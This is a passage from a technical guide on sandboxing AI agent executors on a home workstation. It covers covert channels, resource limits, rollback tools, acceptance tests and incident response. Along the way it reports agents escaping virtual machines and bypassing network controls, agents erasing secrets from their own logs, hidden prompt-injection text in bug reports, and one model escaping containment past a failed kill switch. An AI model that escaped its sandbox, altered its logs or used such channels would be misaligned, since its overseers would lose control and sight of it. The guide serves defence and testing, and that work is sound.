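The evidence that information can pass between programs through shared hardware comes from general computing. Programs that share a processor compete for its caches, which hold recently used data. A program can time its own memory accesses to learn something about what another program is doing, sometimes including parts of a secret key. Security engineers call this a side channel if the other program leaks information by accident and a covert channel if the two programs cooperate.

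Abdollahi and colleagues list timing, performance counters and competition for shared resources as possible covert channels even in Airlock, where the processor protects each virtual machine. They also write that incident reviews have found agents using side and covert channels, but the channel OpenAI documents in detail was the package service.

On the workstation, a covert channel could carry private messages from the mail executor to the web executor, which has network access. An attacker with code running in both could make the mail executor vary its processor use in a pattern that the web executor measures. This is unlikely, since the mail executor has no shell, and misleading the user about a draft would probably be easier. But the coordinator can defend against it with little effort by deleting the web executor's microVM before starting the mail executor's, an order that already suits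 a request like the conference email.

| What executors may share | Possible harm | Evidence in agent systems | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package service | Outage, altered settings, hidden messages | Shown at OpenAI | Separate download-only access, request limits |
| Memory, processor and disk | Other executors slow down or stop | Models have crashed their own sandboxes; harm to neighbors is inferred | Limits on each executor |
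| Host's kernel | One crash or flaw affects every container | Escapes shown in tests with planted flaws | MicroVMs |
| Workspace | One agent plants or overwrites files that another uses | Shown between successive executors in the audit of twelve tools | A separate copy for each executor |
| Local ports | One executor uses a service meant for another program | Shown in the audit of twelve tools | Separate networks, and a login on every service |
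| Graphics processor | Slow responses, data left in its memory | Inferred | One executor at a time |
| Processor caches | Leaked secrets, covert signals | Inferred | Run sensitive executors at different times |

### Three executors in 32 GB

Suppose the workstation has 32 GB of memory. The builder reserves 6 GB for the operating system and the coordinator, and caps each executor at 8 GB:

$$32 - 6 = 26, \qquad 3 \times 8 = 24 \le 26, \qquad 4 \times 8 = 32 > 26$$

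Three executors fit with 2 GB to spare, though the programs that run the microVMs will use some of that. A fourth would often seem to work, because executors rarely all reach their caps at once. If all four do, they need 6 GB more than the machine can give them. The host then has to use the disk as slow extra memory or stop a program, which could be the coordinator. A hijacked executor can make this more likely by filling its own 8 GB.

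The builder should set the caps from measurements of the actual agent. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compared OpenClaw with NanoBot, a smaller agent system, on the same 23 prompts. OpenClaw's peak memory was about 19 times as high on average, although each system fully completed 26% of the prompts. A cap that suits one agent could therefore stop another or waste most of the machine's memory. The workstation's executors don't need equal caps. The mail executor, which runs no agent loop, might need only 1 or 2 GB, leaving more for the tests.

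Rashidi notes that OWASP lists unbounded resource consumption among the main risks in language model applications. Memory is only one of these resources. A runaway test can occupy every processor core while using little memory, and a program that keeps starting copies of itself can reach the kernel's limit on processes. In a container without its own process limit, this can prevent the coordinator from starting new processes, whereas in a microVM it affects only the guest kernel.

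Disk space can run out with less warning. A virtual disk usually takes up space only as the executor writes to it, so a builder can create three 100 GB virtual disks on a 200 GB drive and notice no problem for months. Once the drive is full, the coordinator can't save its log. The builder should keep that log on a partition that executors can't fill, leave at least one core for the coordinator, and limit each executor's process count, disk space and disk traffic. If the executors share one model provider account, a busy agent can also use up the account's rate limit and stop the others.

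### How risk grows with the number of executors

Each executor also gives an attacker another chance to reach the host machine. If each one independently has probability $p$ of causing host compromise in some period, such as a year, the probability that at least one of $k$ executors does so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 1\%$, this is about 3.0% for three executors and 9.6% for ten. These numbers are illustrative because the real probability for a home workstation is unknown.

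The executors on the workstation also differ in how likely they are to be compromised. If the probability were 1% each for the web and code executors and 0.1% for the mail executor, the chance of at least one being compromised would be about 2.1%, so removing the mail executor would barely help. Splitting one job among three executors does not triple the risk, since together they read the same amount of hostile material as one would. The risk rises when a new executor adds exposure, such as another source of packages.

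The assumption of independence is harder to defend because all three microVMs run on the same hypervisor and host kernel. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from a virtual machine on a developer's computer three times. It first used recently published flaws in the host's kernel and then, after a full update, published flaws whose fixes had not yet reached the update system or that nobody had classified as security problems. When the tester rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, the model found several new flaws. Each escape would probably have worked from any other virtual machine with the same setup. At OpenAI, two agents independently took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes on the same day.

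In the extreme case, the executors can fail only through one shared flaw, and an attacker who knows it can use it against all of them. If each executor still has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is also 1%, whether there are three or ten, which is lower than the formula gives. But with three executors, the chance that all of them escape is 1% instead of one in a million. The risk also changes over time. It may be close to zero for months, then very high from the day a flaw becomes known until the user installs the fix.

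Using different isolation software for each executor doesn't solve this, because an attacker needs to break only one of them to reach the host and can choose the weakest. Nested layers, such as the container inside each microVM, help more because the attacker has to break both. At OpenAI, network controls initially stopped an agent that had taken over its virtual machine, but the agent then got past them through the package service. OpenAI concludes that security controls must be independent of one another.

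Anthropic divides the risk of deploying agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The formula covers only the likelihood, so ten executors on a computer with nothing else on it may be a smaller risk than three on the machine that holds the family's tax records.

### Starting the next task clean

An attacker who fails to escape during one task may succeed through a later one. The audit of twelve tools showed that notes, caches and workspaces can all carry an attacker's changes into later tasks. The coordinator can limit this by starting each task in a fresh executor, restoring a saved state, or holding back the agent's file changes until someone accepts them.

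A fresh executor removes the most leftover state, provided the coordinator creates it from an image that no agent has touched. The delay in creating one hardly matters if a task lasts an hour, but it matters much more if an agent tries many approaches and returns to an earlier point whenever one fails. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured software-repair agents that worked this way and went back about 28 times per task. Starting from a clean copy and repeating the earlier commands took 14.2 seconds on average each time, or more than six minutes per task.

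DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last saved state. In the repair tasks, a typical step changed about 12% of the agent process's memory and 0.005% of its files. After each step, DeltaBox freezes the files written so far and puts later changes in a new layer on top. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running process. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds but doesn't delay the agent, which is already waiting for the model. To restore an earlier state, DeltaBox switches to the earlier file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy. This took 1.9 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 and 644 milliseconds for two systems that restore a whole virtual machine.

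DeltaBox is faster partly because it leaves the virtual machine running. An agent's attempts share a guest kernel and a network proxy, and DeltaBox doesn't restore files outside the repository it manages. An attacker who has changed the guest kernel or left a program in another directory therefore survives the rollback. DeltaBox works well for undoing an agent's own mistakes, but the coordinator has to delete the microVM to remove an attacker. Without a limit on saved states, memory use also grew 4.7 times within 28 saves, which could exhaust an executor's 8 GB.

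Any saved state includes whatever an attacker had already done when the coordinator saved it. After an attack, the safest state to restore is one saved before the agent read anything. Restoring an old state can also bring back outdated software or a permission the user has since withdrawn, so policy and logs should be stored separately. Abdollahi and colleagues likewise warn that Airlock doesn't by itself stop someone from replacing its stored data with an older version.

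**Transactional sandboxing.** In a database, a transaction either finishes completely or changes nothing. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) applies this idea to an agent's commands. The software copies the workspace before any command that might change it, and restores the copy if the command reports an error. It recovered from all 20 failures that Yan induced in a workspace of about 250 MB. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but installing a package took 39% longer with the protection (6.51 seconds, up from 4.69).

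A more serious weakness is that recovery happens only after an error, so a hostile package that installs successfully keeps all its changes. A failed test also produces an error, and Yan's algorithm, as written, would then return only a message that the workspace had been restored, without the test results the agent needs to fix the date test. Yan also points out that restoring files can't undo a request to another service, and suggests pairing such actions with ones that reverse them, such as shutting down a server that the agent has rented.

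*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that stores an agent's changes separately from the user's files. The agent sees its own edits but can't commit them, and the user's files stay the same until the user does. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed and lets it undo those changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a file that the rules mark as sensitive.

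The design responds to the 290 misuse reports that Rashidi also discusses. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Zhong and colleagues therefore gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, including one where a tool that should only have checked the code had deleted two files. In the other three, the agent accepted the damage as normal, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate was 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of questions to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task.

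The 11 projects had at most 41 lines of code each, and the agent was trying to help. A hijacked agent wouldn't reverse its own attack, so the user would have to find it during the review. In another test, YoloFS took only 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files, but nobody could check that many by hand. YoloFS also runs in the kernel, so if the builder put it in a microVM's guest kernel, an attacker who took over that kernel could bypass it.

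| Approach | Published cost | Published result | What an attacker can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copy, with earlier commands repeated | 14.2 seconds to go back | Used as a baseline for DeltaBox | Changes to anything outside the copy |
| DeltaBox | 1.9 milliseconds to go back | Saving and restoring took 1–2% of running time, compared with 39–51% for the rival systems | Changes to the guest kernel or to files outside the repository |
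| Yan's transactions | 1.8 seconds for one package installation | Reversed all 20 induced failures | Everything done by a command that reports success |
| YoloFS | 3.5 seconds to commit over 100,000 files | Agent reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks; 3 left to the user | Changes that the user accepts |

The timings are for different operations on different machines, so they don't show which approach is fastest overall. The approaches also do different jobs, and the code executor can combine them. It already gets a fresh microVM for each task, and the patch it returns is a staged change, so the builder would only need to add quick snapshots for undoing mistakes.

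The agent's notes are harder to reset because they are supposed to last. The coordinator should record which task produced each note. If the user later learns that a package was malicious, they can delete every note from the tasks that used it and any later notes that drew on those notes.

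## Testing the boundaries and responding when one fails

The launch file, the policy and the limits on each executor describe how the workstation should behave. To find out whether it does, someone has to attack it, and the best place to start is inside an executor the tester already controls.

A test that starts from outside, with a malicious email or web page, mostly measures whether the model falls for it. Pirch and colleagues ran 16 attacks on one version of OpenClaw with several models. All 16 succeeded with Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, but only five succeeded with GPT-5.5, although OpenClaw's own protections were the same. They did little to adapt their prompts to the other models, and a real attacker would do more. A weak boundary can therefore score well in such a test if the model refuses the attacks.

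Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, used a similar standard when it added coding agents. According to Rashidi, an entry had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use. Jailbreaks that only changed the model's answers didn't count, nor did attacks that needed the agent's unsafe mode. Contestants still demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, the three targets.

### An acceptance procedure

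1. **Copy the system.** The tester sets up the same software and settings on a spare computer, with fake credentials, and records every version.
2. **Plant markers.** A marker is a unique random string. One goes in the user's home directory, one in the coordinator's credential store and one in each of the other executors. If a marker turns up anywhere else, something has leaked.
3. **Watch from outside.** Pirch and colleagues loaded small monitoring programs into the kernel to record file writes and connections as they happened, because an agent can undo a change before anyone looks. Their monitor also had to follow Docker's processes, which start under a different parent from the agent's.
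4. **Check the monitor.** The tester deliberately opens one hole for each check, for example by mounting the folder that holds a marker, and confirms that the test now fails. Without this step, a broken monitor looks like a secure system.
5. **Take over the executor.** The coordinator starts it in the ordinary way. The tester then gets a command line in it, first with the agent's account and then with administrator rights. The model takes no part.
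6. **Run the checks in the table below.** The tester restores a clean saved state before each one, so that leftovers from one attack can't affect the next.
7. **Repeat.** Each executor needs its own test, and a new one after any change to the coordinator, isolation software or launch settings.

| Area | What the tester attempts | Evidence of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read the marker in the home directory, write to every mounted path, follow links to host files | The host's records show no access outside the launch file's list, and the user's original repository is unchanged |
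| Processes | See or stop processes outside the executor, contact the container daemon, start as many processes as possible | Only the executor's own processes are visible, the daemon is out of reach, and the coordinator still responds |
| Network | Connect to a forbidden site by name and by numeric address, to the home router and to services on the host; look up a name on the tester's own server | A recording of network traffic on the host shows only permitted connections, and the tester's server receives no lookup |
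| Credentials | Search files, settings and memory for secrets; use a placeholder from another computer; call the model provider with a different key | The search finds only placeholders, they don't work elsewhere, and the relay discards the tester's key |
| Coordinator messages | Send oversized and malformed messages, a false sender name, a link in place of a file, and a patch that changes after approval | The coordinator refuses and logs each bad message, and applies exactly the patch that the user approved |
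| Other executors | Read their markers, connect to their ports, write to shared services, use up every permitted resource | No marker appears, no connection or write succeeds, and the others finish a standard task in about the usual time |
| Reset | Leave behind a program, a changed setting, an altered package and a note, then end the task | The next executor matches the prepared image, and any surviving note carries a record of the task that wrote it |

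Evidence from a boundary test should come from the host machine, the network or the coordinator, because an error message inside the executor shows only that one method failed. For some checks, inspection is better evidence than an attack. For example, a tester can confirm in the hypervisor's settings that a microVM has no network device, and even many failed connection attempts would add little.

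*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of proprietary products that show why it is worth continuing after the first command runs, since most of the danger was in what the testers found next. The IBM researchers got a command line in a container belonging to an assistant that fixes bugs on GitHub. From there they could reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories. In a platform for building agents, they found a container with unrestricted outgoing connections, leftover certificates and internal addresses, and storage that persisted between instances, where one user could have found another's files.

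The bug-fixing assistant's approval step also had a weakness. Attackers could hide instructions in a bug report's formatting, where the model read them but a person viewing the page couldn't see them. A tester should put invisible text in a message that needs approval and check that the approval card reveals it.

### Four agents and sixteen attacks

The May 2026 case study by Pirch and colleagues examined some of the same issues in OpenClaw, NVIDIA's NemoClaw, IronClaw and Nanobot. IronClaw is a rewrite of OpenClaw that prioritizes security and runs many of its tools in small sandboxes. Nanobot has a core loop of under 6,000 lines.

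The attackers knew the source code and default settings but had no access to the host machine. Eleven attacks used messages from an account allowed to talk to the agent, and the other five used a malicious skill. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, and an attack counted as a success if it worked at least once in three tries. The table shows how many of the attacks that applied to each product succeeded.

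| Protection tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw | Remedy from operating systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Fixed tools that a skill can't replace, with checked arguments |
| Separation of users and skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | A separate context and workspace for each |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | A sandbox that covers every tool |
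| Network and messages | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | One set of limits on every route out, including chat |
| Logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | Append-only logs that only the runtime can write |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 | |

The sandbox results are the clearest. OpenClaw, tested without a sandbox, let attackers rewrite its code, change its settings and collect credentials, while Nanobot's sandbox stopped all five attacks. Both products leave sandboxing off by default, but the researchers turned Nanobot's on because its documentation recommends this. The results are good evidence for having a sandbox, but they can't show which product has the better one. The two sandboxes that failed had small gaps that let an attacker change IronClaw's settings and extract NemoClaw's system prompt.

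A sandbox didn't help against two other attacks, which worked on all four agents. One user could obtain another's private data, and an attacker could make the agent message outsiders. The agent already held both users' data and was allowed to send messages, so neither attack had to bypass the sandbox.

An operating system prevents the first problem by giving each process its own memory. The equivalent for an agent would be a separate context for each user or tool, much as IsolateGPT gives each app its own. None of the four products had this, so the study didn't test the remedy, though the analogy is sensible. OpenClaw's developers could object that it supports only users who trust each other. That is a fair answer for one person's workstation, but it doesn't cover the attack in which one skill read another skill's data.

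Pirch and colleagues don't think every failure has a remedy of this kind. For prompt injection, they too recommend provenance labels and checks outside the model.

The successes in the table are stronger evidence than the failures. An attack that works 20% of the time will fail three times in a row about half the time, because $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$.

### Six products and 205 requests

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of OpenClaw and five related products on 205 cases in 13 categories, from mapping a network to destroying data. The tests produced just over 1,200 interactions, or about one run for each case and product.

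| Product | Where it runs | Successful attacks of 205 | Credential access, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QClaw (Tencent) | User's computer | 113 (55%) | 12 |
| AutoClaw (Zhipu AI) | User's computer | 102 (50%) | 8 |
| KimiClaw (Moonshot AI) | Cloud or user's computer | 84 (41%) | 2 |
| ArkClaw (Volcano Engine) | Cloud | 61 (30%) | 3 |
| OpenClaw | User's computer | 40 (20%) | 0 |
| MaxClaw (MiniMax) | Cloud | 33 (16%) | 1 |

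The published overall rates are slightly lower, for example 54.85% for QClaw, apparently because the summary table divides by 206.

Attackers obtained credentials from QClaw in 12 of 14 cases and sent data out in 12 of 15, even though its design includes a sandbox from Tencent's PC security software. QClaw is built to operate the user's files and programs, so the most likely explanation is that the agent already had access to the secrets, as in Pearl's test of NemoClaw. The attacks could therefore have succeeded without anything escaping the sandbox.

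Wang and colleagues credit QClaw with effective protection when it runs tools, saying that only 17 of the 84 relevant attacks succeeded. But the successes they list for those categories add up to 47, or 56%, so this seems to be an error.

Many of the cases are also weak tests of a boundary. For example, listing the machine's network connections counted as a successful attack, but the same command would reveal almost nothing of value inside a well-isolated executor. An executor could fail many of these tests and still protect the host machine and the user's passwords.

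The scores are a poor basis for ranking the six designs because the products used different models. QClaw used Claude Sonnet 4, AutoClaw used GLM-4.6V, and OpenClaw used GPT-5.4 mini. When the researchers switched OpenClaw to Kimi K2.5, successful attacks rose from 40 to 50. KimiClaw had 84 with the same model, so the product matters too, but KimiClaw also had different tools and a web interface that blocked certain words. OpenClaw has the second-best score of the six, but it was the only product to fail every test in the case study by Pirch and colleagues.

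A fair comparison of two designs would use the same computer, files, permissions and markers, and start from a command line in each executor. A second comparison, with the same model in both designs, could then measure how often an attacker reaches a command line.

### What zero failures means

No attack succeeded in the 29 cases that required OpenClaw, with GPT-5.4 mini, to obtain attack tools or send data out. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of "relatively complete" protection, but 29 cases are too few to support that conclusion.

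Suppose each trial independently has probability $p$ of failing. The probability that all $n$ trials are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 29 trials, the bound is about 10%, and it applies only to the configuration tested. With Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw failed five of the same 29 cases.

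If 300 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure. Even 1% may be too high for an executor that runs ten tasks a day, since it would allow a failure every ten days on average. These bounds use the approximation $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials, which is inaccurate when $n$ is very small. The exact formula, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, gives 63% for three trials.

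The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If a script tries to open a host file that isn't mounted, running it 300 times reveals little more than running it once. Running 300 different tasks, with packages chosen at random from those the user might install, would reveal much more about ordinary accidents.

The bound assumes random trials, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. The code executor might install 300 random packages safely and then receive one written to exploit a flaw that none of them touched. Attackers can also practice first. The GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested gave detailed feedback even when an attack failed, so an attacker could refine the attack in a private repository before trying it on a valuable one.

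The best evidence that a boundary will hold against such an attacker is that somebody capable tried hard to break it and couldn't. The report of such a test should state the time, budget, tools and any models used. Its findings go out of date as models improve.

OpenAI runs tests like this continually, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that groups of the company's strongest models try to break out of its research environment or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists three kinds of findings from this work: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks.

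These are a laboratory's training systems, where some models haven't finished their safety training and thousands of agents may work together. A home user doesn't need tests on that scale, but a builder could still have a capable model attack a copy of the code executor after each major update. The test would run inside another virtual machine with no route to the internet or the home network. If the model refuses to attack, that doesn't count as a pass for the executor.

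### Logs and warning signs

Pirch and colleagues asked each agent to delete a secret from its own session log, and three of the four did. Most agents keep a plain text log that a malicious skill can overwrite.

The coordinator and the network proxy should therefore write the logs where no executor can reach them. If the agent loop runs in the executor, its account of what the model read and decided is still useful, but it comes from the component under investigation, so the investigator has to compare it with the logs written outside. Eykholt and colleagues found that products didn't always record the model's reasoning, its actions and the results, which made it harder to work out why an agent had misbehaved.

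An attacker who compromises the host can alter or delete logs stored there, so the coordinator should also send each entry to an outside append-only store, as Airlock does. Each entry can include a digest of the previous one, which makes a missing or altered entry easy to detect. An attacker who controls the host could recalculate every digest, so the coordinator must also store the latest one off the host. Because logs can contain private messages and keys, the coordinator should leave out secrets and limit who can read the rest.

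Ordinary monitoring can miss a hijacked agent because its traffic comes from a trusted machine. In tests by Eykholt and colleagues, the cloud's existing monitors didn't flag the attacks. The coordinator can do better by comparing activity with the task. For example, a date test has no reason to upload a gigabyte. Some markers from the acceptance test, such as fake passwords, can also stay in place permanently. No legitimate task uses a fake password, so any attempt to use one is a strong warning.

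| Failure | Possible signs | What to treat as exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover of one executor | Many refused connections or malformed messages, heavy processor use after the task ends, unexplained crashes | Everything in it and every credential it could use |
| Data theft | Large uploads to a permitted site, long runs of strange name lookups | Every file and message the executor had read |
| Stolen credential | Use from an unfamiliar address or when no task was running | Everything that the credential allows |
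| Takeover of another executor | One executor's marker in another's files or output | Both executors |
| Failed reset | A new executor that doesn't match its image | Every task since the last known clean start |
| Coordinator takeover | An unfamiliar paired device, a changed policy, an action that no user requested | All credentials and executors |
| Host compromise | An unfamiliar startup program, an unexpected process started by the isolation software, use of the marker in the home directory | The whole machine and every account used on it |

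Crashes deserve more attention than they usually get, because a frozen microVM may be the only visible trace of an attack. SandboxEscapeBench showed that a failed escape can freeze the sandbox.

### Stopping an executor and recovering

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, not counting the time needed to detect a problem and make that decision. It acts on the servers that run the models, so researchers' programs don't each need a stop function. If Control Room goes down, the models' output stops too. In one recent containment failure, 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI's monitoring detected the activity within 15 minutes, but the job stopped only about two and a half hours later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the kill switch had failed.

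The workstation needs a different kind of stop because a malicious program in an executor can keep running without the model. The small service that starts the executors should be able to pause a whole microVM and disconnect it without relying on the coordinator, which an attacker may control. The user could give the order from a paired phone or, as a last resort, switch the computer off.

The service can also imitate Control Room's behavior during a breakdown. Every 30 seconds, the coordinator would renew each executor's permission to run, and the service would pause any executor whose permission had expired. If the coordinator crashed, its executors would stop within half a minute. This wouldn't help against a hijacked coordinator, which could keep renewing the permission.

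When a warning looks serious, the user can respond in this order:

1. **Pause and disconnect the executor.** Pausing is better than deleting because it preserves the contents of memory, including programs that the attacker never saved to disk. If the host machine itself may have fallen, the user should disconnect the whole computer.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The user should do this at the service that issued each one, because a change in the coordinator doesn't affect a stolen copy. Email comes first because of password resets. Some services keep existing sessions open after a password change, so the user also has to sign out every device. After a suspected host compromise, all of this has to happen on another device.
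3. **Cancel pending work.** The coordinator discards the executor's queued messages, drafts and approval requests, and withdraws any standing permissions it had.
4. **Preserve the evidence.** The user saves the executor's memory and disk, the outside logs, the launch settings and the software versions. The saved copy still contains the attacker's programs and possibly private data, so it should be encrypted and opened only on an isolated machine.
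5. **Find how far the attack went.** The logs and markers may show that it stayed in one executor. If the evidence is unclear, the user should assume the wider failure. Any patch that the executor returned needs a fresh review, and so do the changes already pushed to the repository's server.
6. **Rebuild.** For one executor, this means fixing the cause, deleting its caches and suspect notes, and starting again from the prepared image or a state saved before the attack. After host compromise, the user has to reinstall the operating system from clean installation media and restore personal files from an earlier backup, without restoring old programs or settings.
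7. **Test again.** The tester adds the attacker's route to the acceptance procedure and runs all of it before the coordinator receives any new credentials.

The second and fourth steps can conflict. Saving several gigabytes of memory may take minutes, and a thief can use a stolen key from anywhere in that time, so one person working alone should revoke the credentials first and leave the executor paused. If an executor runs in a plain container and the software can't save the executor's memory, the user should still stop the executor and accept the loss of evidence.
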